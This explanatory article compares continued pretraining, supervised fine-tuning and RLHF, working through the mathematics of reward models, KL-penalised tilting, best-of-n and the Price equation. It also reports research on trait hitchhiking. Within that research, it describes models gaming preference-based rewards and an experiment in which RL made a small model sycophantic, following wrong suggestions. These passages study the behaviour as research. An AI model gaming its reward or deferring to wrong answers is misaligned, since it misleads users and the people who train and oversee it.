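# How RLHF differs from supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining in what each can add to a model

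## What do continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each do to a model?

A large language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, then trains it further before releasing it to the public as ChatGPT or Gemini. The further training takes three main forms. Continued pretraining trains the model on more documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on prompts paired with finished answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, people compare them, and training makes the model produce the kind they prefer more often.

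Continued pretraining and SFT train the model on text that may contain things it would never have written, while RLHF trains it on human judgments of text it has already written. This difference suggests that the first two methods can add something to a model and RLHF can only select from what is already there, though that may be true for some things and not others, depending on whether we mean a fact, an ability, a style, a value or a whole character.

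### The base model

Training on text alone produces a base model, which does nothing but predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard loss. For a text of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}),$$

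where $s_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the sum down, and at the model's output layer the correction for each token is proportional to $1 - p$. The push is therefore strongest exactly where the text was least expected. Nothing in the formula requires that the model could have written the text itself.

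A base model continues text, so when given a question it often writes something other than an answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on fine-tuning that the pretrained-only version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", since the question looks like a line from an exam paper. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how GPT-3 continued the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." It responded with more requests of the same sort, for the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution.

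### Training on documents and on written answers

Continued pretraining applies the loss above to every token of new documents. Developers call it midtraining when it is a planned stage before chat training. Suppose the new documents include a page from a children's encyclopaedia about Apollo 11. The names, the date and the short plain sentences all count towards the loss, so with enough such pages the model gets better at producing them. But the documents don't include the request, or any other request followed by an explanation, so the model may well still respond to it with more requests.

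Developers use continued pretraining to improve a model in a particular subject or language. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that began as Kimi K2.5, a finished model from China, and was then trained further on mostly code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run of 100 billion tokens meant to strengthen Indian languages. Only a tenth of those tokens were Indian-language text, much of it machine-translated from English; the rest repeated the earlier training mixture.

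SFT keeps the same loss but applies it only to the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model treated as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The model still receives the prompt as context, but the developer masks it out of the loss. For agents, which are models that call software tools and read the results, developers can mask the tool outputs as well. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, counts the assistant's responses and tool calls towards the loss and masks the user's instructions and the tool outputs. The masked part can be large. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published recipe for training a chat model, reports 44.5 billion tokens of SFT data, of which 27.0 billion count towards the loss.

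Asked to explain the moon landing, a contractor might write: "People flew to the moon in a rocket. They walked around, picked up some rocks and came home." The model learns from those words, and also learns that an explanation follows a request for one. If the second sentence contained a mistake, the model would learn from that too. CSET lists this among the limits of SFT, along with the lack of any standard way to train a model away from an especially bad answer, since the loss only makes the supplied text more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, the copying of an expert's actions in robotics. During training the model always continues from the expert's words, but in use it continues from its own, so small departures from what the expert would write can compound.

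### Training on scores

RLHF is based on the observation that comparing answers is easier than writing them. Liu and colleagues point out that there is often no single correct answer for properties such as politeness or tone. So the developer has the model answer each prompt several times and asks people to rank the results. Suppose the model gives four answers about the moon landing. One is a list of further requests, one is accurate but uses technical terms such as "orbital insertion", one is short, simple and true, and one is short and simple but falsely describes the astronauts as still living on the moon. A rater puts the short, true answer first and the list last.

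The rankings train a second network, the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with the final layer replaced by an output of one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt and an answer. The link between that number and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

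with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance of either choice; a gap of two points means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The loss falls as the reward model puts larger gaps in the right direction. Only gaps matter. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so a reward has no meaning on its own, only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

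Now the raters can go home. The policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO limits how far any one update can move the policy. The objective also contains a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model:

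$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right].$$

The penalty subtracts $2.3\beta$ points of reward from an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model. It is there because the reward model fits human choices imperfectly, and without a penalty the policy will find answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. The policy that maximizes this objective reweights the starting model's own answers, which is the mathematical basis for describing RLHF as selection.

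Jiang and colleagues compare the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning, which are similar. SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for an answer somebody supplied, while reinforcement learning moves them along the same quantity multiplied by $r(x,y)$, for an answer the policy sampled. SFT can even be rewritten as reinforcement learning in which the supplied answer gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and every other answer gets zero. If the model would produce the contractor's two sentences once in a billion attempts, the implied reward is a billion. SFT can therefore teach an answer that sampling would never produce. In RLHF, an answer that is never sampled gets no score, and its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other answers.

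In the moon-landing case, the model receives only a number for each of its own attempts. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates how much information such numbers can hold. When the model samples $k$ answers to a prompt and each is marked right or wrong, all the useful information is in the marks, which hold at most $k$ bits. A reward model's graded score can hold more, but the human judgement behind it also carries little information, since a ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders, or about 4.6 bits. The contractor's two sentences hold far more, although much of it (the choice of "rocket" over "spaceship", for instance) has nothing to do with what makes the answer good. The paper suggests that this irrelevant detail is why SFT does worse than reinforcement learning when only a handful of parameters can change.

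Three variants of RLHF are common. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the sampling loop, and trains the policy on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop of sampling, scoring and updating but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program against its tests. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers, a reward model or a check picks the best, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on those, so the model trains on text it wrote itself.

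### InstructGPT

RLHF became a standard tool through the pipeline used to train InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 using SFT, reward modelling and PPO, following earlier work on summarising text. About 40 contractors supplied the human demonstrations and rankings. The prompts came from these contractors and from customers of OpenAI's API.

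| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers', so the answers in the whole SFT set, including validation examples, total about 620,000 tokens. Ranking nine answers to a prompt yields 36 pairs, so the rankings provided many more comparisons than there were prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on all the pairs from a prompt at once, because it overfit when they shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset.

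Labellers then compared the models' outputs. They rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt higher, the SFT model higher still, and the RLHF models highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), to GPT-3 with worked examples in 71%, and to the SFT model in 73%. The 73% figure measures the effect of RLHF itself, which is what the rankings added to the demonstrations. Spending the same labelling money on more demonstrations might have closed part of the gap.

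Labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences as those who had, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the forty people who produced it, though any two of those people agreed only about 73% of the time. Two other results help show what the raters were rewarding. They preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and it is hard to believe that the smaller model knew more. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples of each. Raters preferred the SFT model to both, although it had learned from fewer than 13,000 examples. All three models were trained with the same loss function but on different answers.

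After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and feared that developers would avoid a method that made models less capable. To reduce it, they added a third term to the objective, $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi(x)]$, which is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, computed on text from GPT-3's original training data. This recovered most of the lost performance with little reduction in reward, though some gap remained on DROP, SQuAD and translation. They had also tried a larger KL penalty, but it cut the reward heavily and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. OpenAI called the version with pretraining text mixed in InstructGPT. The final behaviour of this textbook case of RLHF therefore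 cannot be credited to human scores alone, because the model also went through SFT before reinforcement learning and trained on pretraining text during it.

### Pipelines in 2026

Four years later the stages have the same names, but much of what goes into them has changed. The biggest change in SFT is who writes the answers. The Rufus-Air recipe uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, and Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation. Several of the datasets contain answers written by DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI models. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 produced most of both the tasks and the worked solutions. Fine-tuning on another model's outputs is called distillation; the other model is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. As in 2022, the student learns from text it did not write, but that text now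 comes from another model instead of a person.

SFT datasets have also grown. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, open models commonly use tens of millions of SFT examples. *Avalon-M1* instead used 38,374 examples from a single teacher, GLM-5.2, to limit bias in the model and leave it room to explore during reinforcement learning. That choice only makes sense if SFT narrows the range of behavior that reinforcement learning can draw on.

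Reinforcement learning has grown even more, and most of it no longer uses human preferences. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a short SFT stage precedes a long reinforcement learning stage on coding, office, visual and security tasks. At each step the policy writes 16 answers to each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 answers, each well over 100,000 tokens long. By comparison, InstructGPT's entire PPO set had 31,144 prompts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the reinforcement learning stage for the larger of its two models. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek extends training past a single run by merging the resulting models and starting again from the merged model. Preference training is still used, but in a smaller role. Rufus-Air goes through seven stages after SFT, and its designers put RLHF last because a preference-based reward is the easiest to game and they wanted to keep the model's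 exposure to it as short as possible. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) still uses DPO, between SFT and reinforcement learning.

The order of the stages is no longer fixed either. For three of its models, the K2-Horizon team ran SFT after reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the frontier recipe as a loop. In its example, the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, SFT was followed by reinforcement learning, and then both were repeated. The second round of SFT used the best outputs of the first round of reinforcement learning, picked by rejection sampling. The label "SFT" can therefore mislead, because the stage brings in outside text if it trains on a stronger teacher's answers but not if it trains on the model's own best answers.

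OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and could teach few new ones because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Some of InstructGPT's behaviour fits this account. It followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either, and GPT-3 could do the same with careful prompting. But OpenAI's argument depends on the small amount of training, and training runs have grown. One step of MiMo-V2.6's training processes between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. If scale was the only limit, reinforcement learning may now be adding new capabilities. If the limit instead comes from training on scores of the model's own answers, a larger run will only select more thoroughly among the capabilities the model already has.

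## In what sense does RLHF select from outputs a model already produces?

The policy that exactly solves the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. RLHF selects in the sense that it reweights answers the model could already produce. This reweighting alone doesn't rule out any answer, because a language model gives every answer a probability above zero. Training imposes a stronger limit, because it can only score answers that the model happens to write.

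### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a candidate solution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

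$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Mathematicians call reweighting the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$ exponential tilting. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that updates of this form have the same algebra as Bayes's rule. Here the starting model takes the place of the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood.

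Suppose a starting model responds to the moon-landing request with a list of further requests 90% of the time, an accurate but technical explanation 9% of the time, and a short, simple, true explanation 1% of the time. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are then $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$. Multiplying the three probabilities by these gives weights of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.55, and dividing by their sum, 2.11, gives new probabilities of about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. The short explanation is now about 26 times as likely as before, but the useless list is still the most likely response.

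At its optimum, RLHF changes the ratio between the probabilities of two answers only if their rewards differ. If two explanations are identical except that one uses "rocket" and the other "spaceship", and the reward model gives them the same score, the optimal policy produces them in the same proportion as the model did before RLHF.

The same calculation applies to the contractor's two sentences about people who flew to the moon and picked up some rocks. Before RLHF, the model would write them once in a billion attempts. The reward model gives them the top score of 3, so their multiplier is $e^6 \approx 403$. After rescaling, their probability is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in five million. The best available answer is now 190 times as likely, but it is still so rare that users will almost never see it.

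Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.05$, with the same rewards, raises the probability of the contractor's sentences to 98%. Repeating RLHF can have the same effect. If a developer runs it to its optimum ten times at $\beta = 0.5$, using each result as the starting model for the next run, the ten multipliers combine into the multiplier for $\beta = 0.05$. The formula permanently excludes an answer only if its starting probability is exactly zero, and the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities never outputs zero. So the formula for the optimum isn't enough to prove that RLHF adds nothing new.

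### Rare answers during training

Training approaches the optimum only through answers the model samples. With 16 answers per prompt, the number Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6, training would have to repeat the moon-landing prompt about 62 million times, on average, before the model wrote the contractor's sentences once.

The same limit appears in the gradients. Give each complete answer its own logit, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability. In expectation, the policy gradient pushes the logit of answer $y$ by

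$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's answers, here 0.11. SFT on that answer pushes the same logit by $1 - \pi(y)$. (The KL penalty contributes nothing to the first step, since the policy and the starting model are still identical.) The two formulas treat rarity in opposite ways.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability at the optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Policy-gradient push | SFT push, if supplied |
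|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of further requests | 0.90 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.099 | 0.10 |
| Accurate but technical | 0.09 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.91 |
| Short, simple and true | 0.01 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.019 | 0.99 |
| The contractor's sentences | $10^{-9}$ | 3 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.00 |

For the contractor's sentences, the SFT push is more than 300 million times as strong as the policy gradient's. Because the model writes the technical explanation nine times as often as the simple one, the policy gradient pushes the technical one four times as hard, even though the simple one has the higher reward.

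The figure of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ is an average over a very rare event and a great many occasions on which nothing happens. The update rule of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common alternative to PPO, makes this clear. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write it out for a policy that stores a separate logit for every answer. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to a prompt, and each gets an advantage $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The logit of any answer $c$ then moves by

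$$\frac{\eta}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \big[ \mathbb{1}\{a_i = c\} - \pi(c) \big],$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the $\pi(c)$ terms cancel, and an answer that is missing from the group gets a push of exactly zero. A group whose answers all earn the same reward produces no update at all. But if the contractor's sentences did turn up once among 15 lists of further requests, their advantage would be about 3.9, and their logit would get a push that hardly depends on how rare they were. Reinforcement learning can promote a one-in-a-billion answer perfectly well if it ever sees one.

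Goldberg (2023) made an early version of this point in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, observing that if a model never writes "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no such answer to encourage. Goldberg suggested first teaching the phrase with some SFT, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when it is appropriate. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the argument from phrases to the motives behind them, arguing that exploration determines what the reward function evaluates.

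Because the push grows with an answer's probability, early leads compound. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in a simple model of how the starting policy shapes reinforcement learning. In a calculation with just two answers, a better answer that starts out rare takes over in a time roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability. An answer that starts at one in a billion therefore takes about ten million times as long as one that starts at one in a hundred, even when the average gradient is known exactly.

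The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns the same idea into a forecast for real training runs. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the sampled answers with mean advantage $\bar A$, its log-weight should grow in each batch by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that belongs to the training recipe. By this rule, a behaviour found in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2 gains as much as one found in 10% with an advantage of 0.2. The Beam team fitted the constant on a single run and then predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at $r = 0.79$, better than predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone (pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct). That leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained, but it is good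 evidence that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning largely determines what reinforcement learning can build on. The team also found that the prevalence of a behaviour could change dramatically during training, so a behaviour that is uncommon after SFT won't necessarily stay uncommon.

### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also select without training, by drawing $n$ answers from the starting model, scoring them, and keeping the best. This is called best-of-$n$. In the moon-landing example with $n = 16$, and ignoring the contractor's sentences, it returns the list of requests 19% of the time, the technical explanation 67% and the simple one 15%. The chance that an answer appears in $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its chance in one draw, so best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times as common. The developer would need about 700 million draws to have an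 even chance of returning the contractor's sentences.

Best-of-$n$ also has a simple bound on how far it moves from the starting model. For any answer, let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score lower. If no two answers have the same score, a single draw has a $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ draws has a $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

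$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only reduce this value, so it is an upper bound. For $n = 16$ the bound is 1.84, while the actual value in the example is 1.44 because many draws tie. For a thousand draws the bound is 5.9, and for a billion it is 19.7. Distance from the starting model grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so a policy that looks only moderately far away may reflect selection from an enormous number of them.

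So a small KL divergence from the starting model doesn't prove that training only selected from outputs the model already produced. The tilted policy with $\beta = 0.5$ has a KL divergence of 0.92. If a developer used SFT to raise the probability of the contractor's sentences from one in a billion to one in twenty, and scaled everything else down evenly, the divergence would be only 0.84. Yet that model would regularly produce sentences that no feasible search of the original could have found. A better check is to compare the trained model with best-of-$n$ from the original, using a large but feasible $n$. Pass@k tests of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities use the same logic.

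Rejection sampling trains the model on answers picked this way. It uses the SFT loss but has the effect of reinforcement learning. Suppose a check keeps a fraction $a$ of the model's answers. A passing answer $y$ has frequency $\pi(y)/a$ among those kept, so on average SFT pushes its logit by $\pi(y)/a - \pi(y)$. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing pushes it by $\pi(y)(1 - a)$. The SFT push is the policy-gradient push divided by $a$, and the same is true for failing answers. The two methods therefore push every answer in the same direction, and SFT takes a larger step when few answers pass. If this kind of SFT is run to completion, it keeps the passing answers in their old proportions and removes the rest. The tilting formula gives the same result for a pass-or-fail reward as $\beta$ approaches zero.

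Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best answers is a form of selection. This is not quite true if the developer edits the answers before training on them. An intermediate case is when the model writes answers with a hint in the prompt and is then trained on them with the hint removed. The model wrote every word, but without the hint it might have produced these answers only once in a billion attempts.

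### Traits that rise without a reward

People care less about individual answers than about properties that answers share, such as flattery, length or honesty. Selection changes how common these properties are even when the reward doesn't depend on them. Suppose the technical and simple explanations of the moon landing both open with "Imagine", and the list of requests doesn't. The word doesn't affect the reward, but the share of answers that open with it rises from 10% under the starting model to 57% under the tilted policy.

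Evolutionary biology has an equation for this. George Price introduced it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues derive it for a model in training. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let $\omega$ be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The average of the trait changes by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s],$$

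with both terms computed over the old model's answers. The first term, selection, is positive if the answers that became more common have more of the trait than the rest. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait score of a fixed answer. For a property of the text it is zero, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For a property of the model's internal activity it need not be zero, because training can change how the model represents the same text. In the "Imagine" example the covariance is 0.47, which is the whole of the rise from 10% to 57%.

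Soubki and colleagues call the spread of an unrewarded trait "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins may have spread in the same way. Soubki and colleagues first studied hitchhiking in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward, and a trait whose correlation with quality the researchers could set. Over 2,000 GRPO updates with the same reward function, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no answer had the trait at the start, it could not spread, however well it would have correlated with the reward.

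Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as $(36+22) \times 6$. Except in a control group, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the four options. These suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by changing one wrong suggestion to another and checking whether the model's answer followed. After 100 updates, the models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. In the 10%, 25% and no-suggestion conditions, the effect of changing the suggestion stayed near zero. This makes sense because, with four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess.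 Estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

In this experiment, copying the suggestion helped cause the reward that reinforced it, because a model that is bad at arithmetic can often get rewarded by agreeing with someone who is right half the time. The toy policy is a cleaner demonstration because its trait had no effect on reward. But the arithmetic result may be closer to what worries developers, since the reward was correct in every case and training still produced a model that agrees with wrong answers.

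In the last experiment, the traits were features inside the model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to get 32,768 features from layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. They followed 15 of them while the model trained on grade-school maths problems for 20 steps: five that were initially positively correlated with reward, five negatively correlated and five uncorrelated. They trained only the layers after layer 12, so the features of any given text could not change and the transmission term was zero. The positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell, levelling off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving. The estimates tracked the step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98.

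That correlation is expected, because the Price equation follows from the definitions, so a correct estimate has to match the measured change apart from sampling error. Mann, in *The Price Equation Since Price*, notes that people usually treat the equation as a description of how a population's average changes, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* classes it as accounting that supplies no independent law of change. Soubki and colleagues agree that it doesn't forecast. Computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, and by then the trait has already changed. The equation does break down the cause of the change, and the experiments show that a developer can estimate that breakdown from a modest number of samples.

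When RLHF reinforces an unwanted trait because it appears in high-reward answers, a developer can subtract a penalty for the trait from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. This works only if the model also produces good answers without the trait. In the moon-landing example, every decent explanation opens with "Imagine". A one-point penalty for the word cuts the share of answers that use it from 57% to 15%, but the average quality of the answers, on the original scale, falls from 0.83 to 0.22. If the model had sometimes written good explanations with a different opening, training with the penalty would have made those more common. Because it never did, the quickest fix is to write some and train the model on them with SFT.

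Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes the analysis of causes further. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the pressure behind a misaligned trait as well as the trait itself. This question is harder than the one the Price equation answers, because in a realistic run many pressures act at once and a trait can covary with reward for several reasons. Apollo Research says the team verified the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models, and it presents such measurements as a way to test arguments about AI motives that have so far been mostly qualitative.

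### Text from outside the model

The derivation of the Price equation doesn't depend on a reward, so the equation applies to any training step, including SFT on an answer that the model would in practice never have written. If SFT raises the probability of the contractor's answer from one in a billion to one in two, then $\omega$ for that answer is 500 million and the covariance accounts for the entire change. In a formal sense, every method in this field selects, because each redistributes probability over the same set of possible strings. The claim that RLHF "only reweights" is also true of SFT, so it doesn't distinguish the two methods.

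The methods differ in which strings ever get a score or a place in the training data. A thousand answers from the old model would give a covariance estimate of about zero for that SFT step, even though the actual change was enormous, because none of them would contain the contractor's sentences. For a GRPO step, the same estimate would be close to the actual change, as it was in the sycophancy experiment, because the answers that drove the update came from the same distribution as the sample. This suggests a workable definition in which a training step selects if a feasible number of samples from the model beforehand would have revealed what the step made more common, and injects if they would not. What counts as feasible depends on the computing budget, so the boundary moves as computing gets cheaper. *PRICE-RL*, a method for designing biological sequences, makes a similar distinction within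 a single algorithm by splitting each update into a selection part, which reweights variants the policy already supports, and a transmission part, which moves the policy into new regions.

Direct preference optimisation falls on both sides of this boundary, depending on who wrote the answers. DPO comes straight from the tilting formula. The rearranged version expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant, which cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the gap between two rewards. What remains is the DPO loss:

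$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right).$$

At the start of training, this loss raises the preferred answer's logit by $\beta/2$ and lowers the rejected answer's logit by the same amount, no matter how rare either answer is. With $\beta = 0.5$, the contractor's sentences would get a push of 0.25, nearly 90 million times the push they get from the policy gradient.

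Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many different models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 answers that it is Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. Suppose a developer uses this pair to train a third model that, before this training, would never name Ramaphosa. DPO trains the model directly on text that contains the name, so it can add an answer the model would not have produced. In RLHF, the pair trains only the reward model. The third model can learn the name from the pair only if it writes "Ramaphosa" itself and gets a high score for it, so the human judgement only helps select among answers the model already produces.

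Even the DPO case is only partly injection, because the loss depends on the relative probability of the two answers. Making "Jacob Zuma" less likely lowers the loss just as well as making "Cyril Ramaphosa" more likely, and both probabilities can fall if Zuma's falls faster. SFT on GPT-4's answer can lower its loss only by making that answer more likely. When both answers in each pair come from the model itself, DPO selects in much the same way as RLHF, though from answers that become outdated as the model changes. Researchers call training on the model's own current answers on-policy and training on any other text off-policy.

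### Answers that nobody sampled

The argument so far has treated every answer as an independent entry in a table, so that rewarding one leaves the others alone except for the rescaling. In a neural network, all answers to all prompts depend on the same weights. If a training step rewards answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A$, the log-probability of some other answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

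$$\eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The dot product measures how far the two answers rely on the same weights in the same way. In a table it is zero for any two different prompts. In a language model, rewarding a simple explanation of the moon landing will probably also make a simple explanation of volcanoes more likely, even if no training prompt asked about volcanoes. The changes reinforcement learning makes may be especially likely to spread this way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that almost all of the gain in reasoning came from a rank-one part of the change to the weights. A rank-one change to a weight matrix adds one fixed pattern to the layer's output whenever the input resembles another fixed pattern, so it cannot store a separate correction for each prompt.

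Developers now make use of this spread. OpenAI trained a model on mostly standard reinforcement-learning data, with a small fraction that rewarded beneficial traits, and reported that alignment improved broadly, beyond what the dataset covered. The answers sampled in training would therefore not have shown all the behaviour that changed.

For this reason, some researchers prefer to describe selection as acting on computations inside the model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean a computation within an AI that influences its actions and that gains or loses influence in training. A habit such as checking one's arithmetic may affect thousands of different answers and be rewarded through each of them, even if each answer is rare. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such pattern, reasoning about how to earn reward. The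 rarer the pattern was at the start, the more diverse the training tasks had to be for it to become dominant, but enough diversity always made up for a lower starting probability. This result depends on assumptions the author chose, but it shows why the rarity of an answer to one prompt is a poor guide to whether training will strengthen the pattern behind it.

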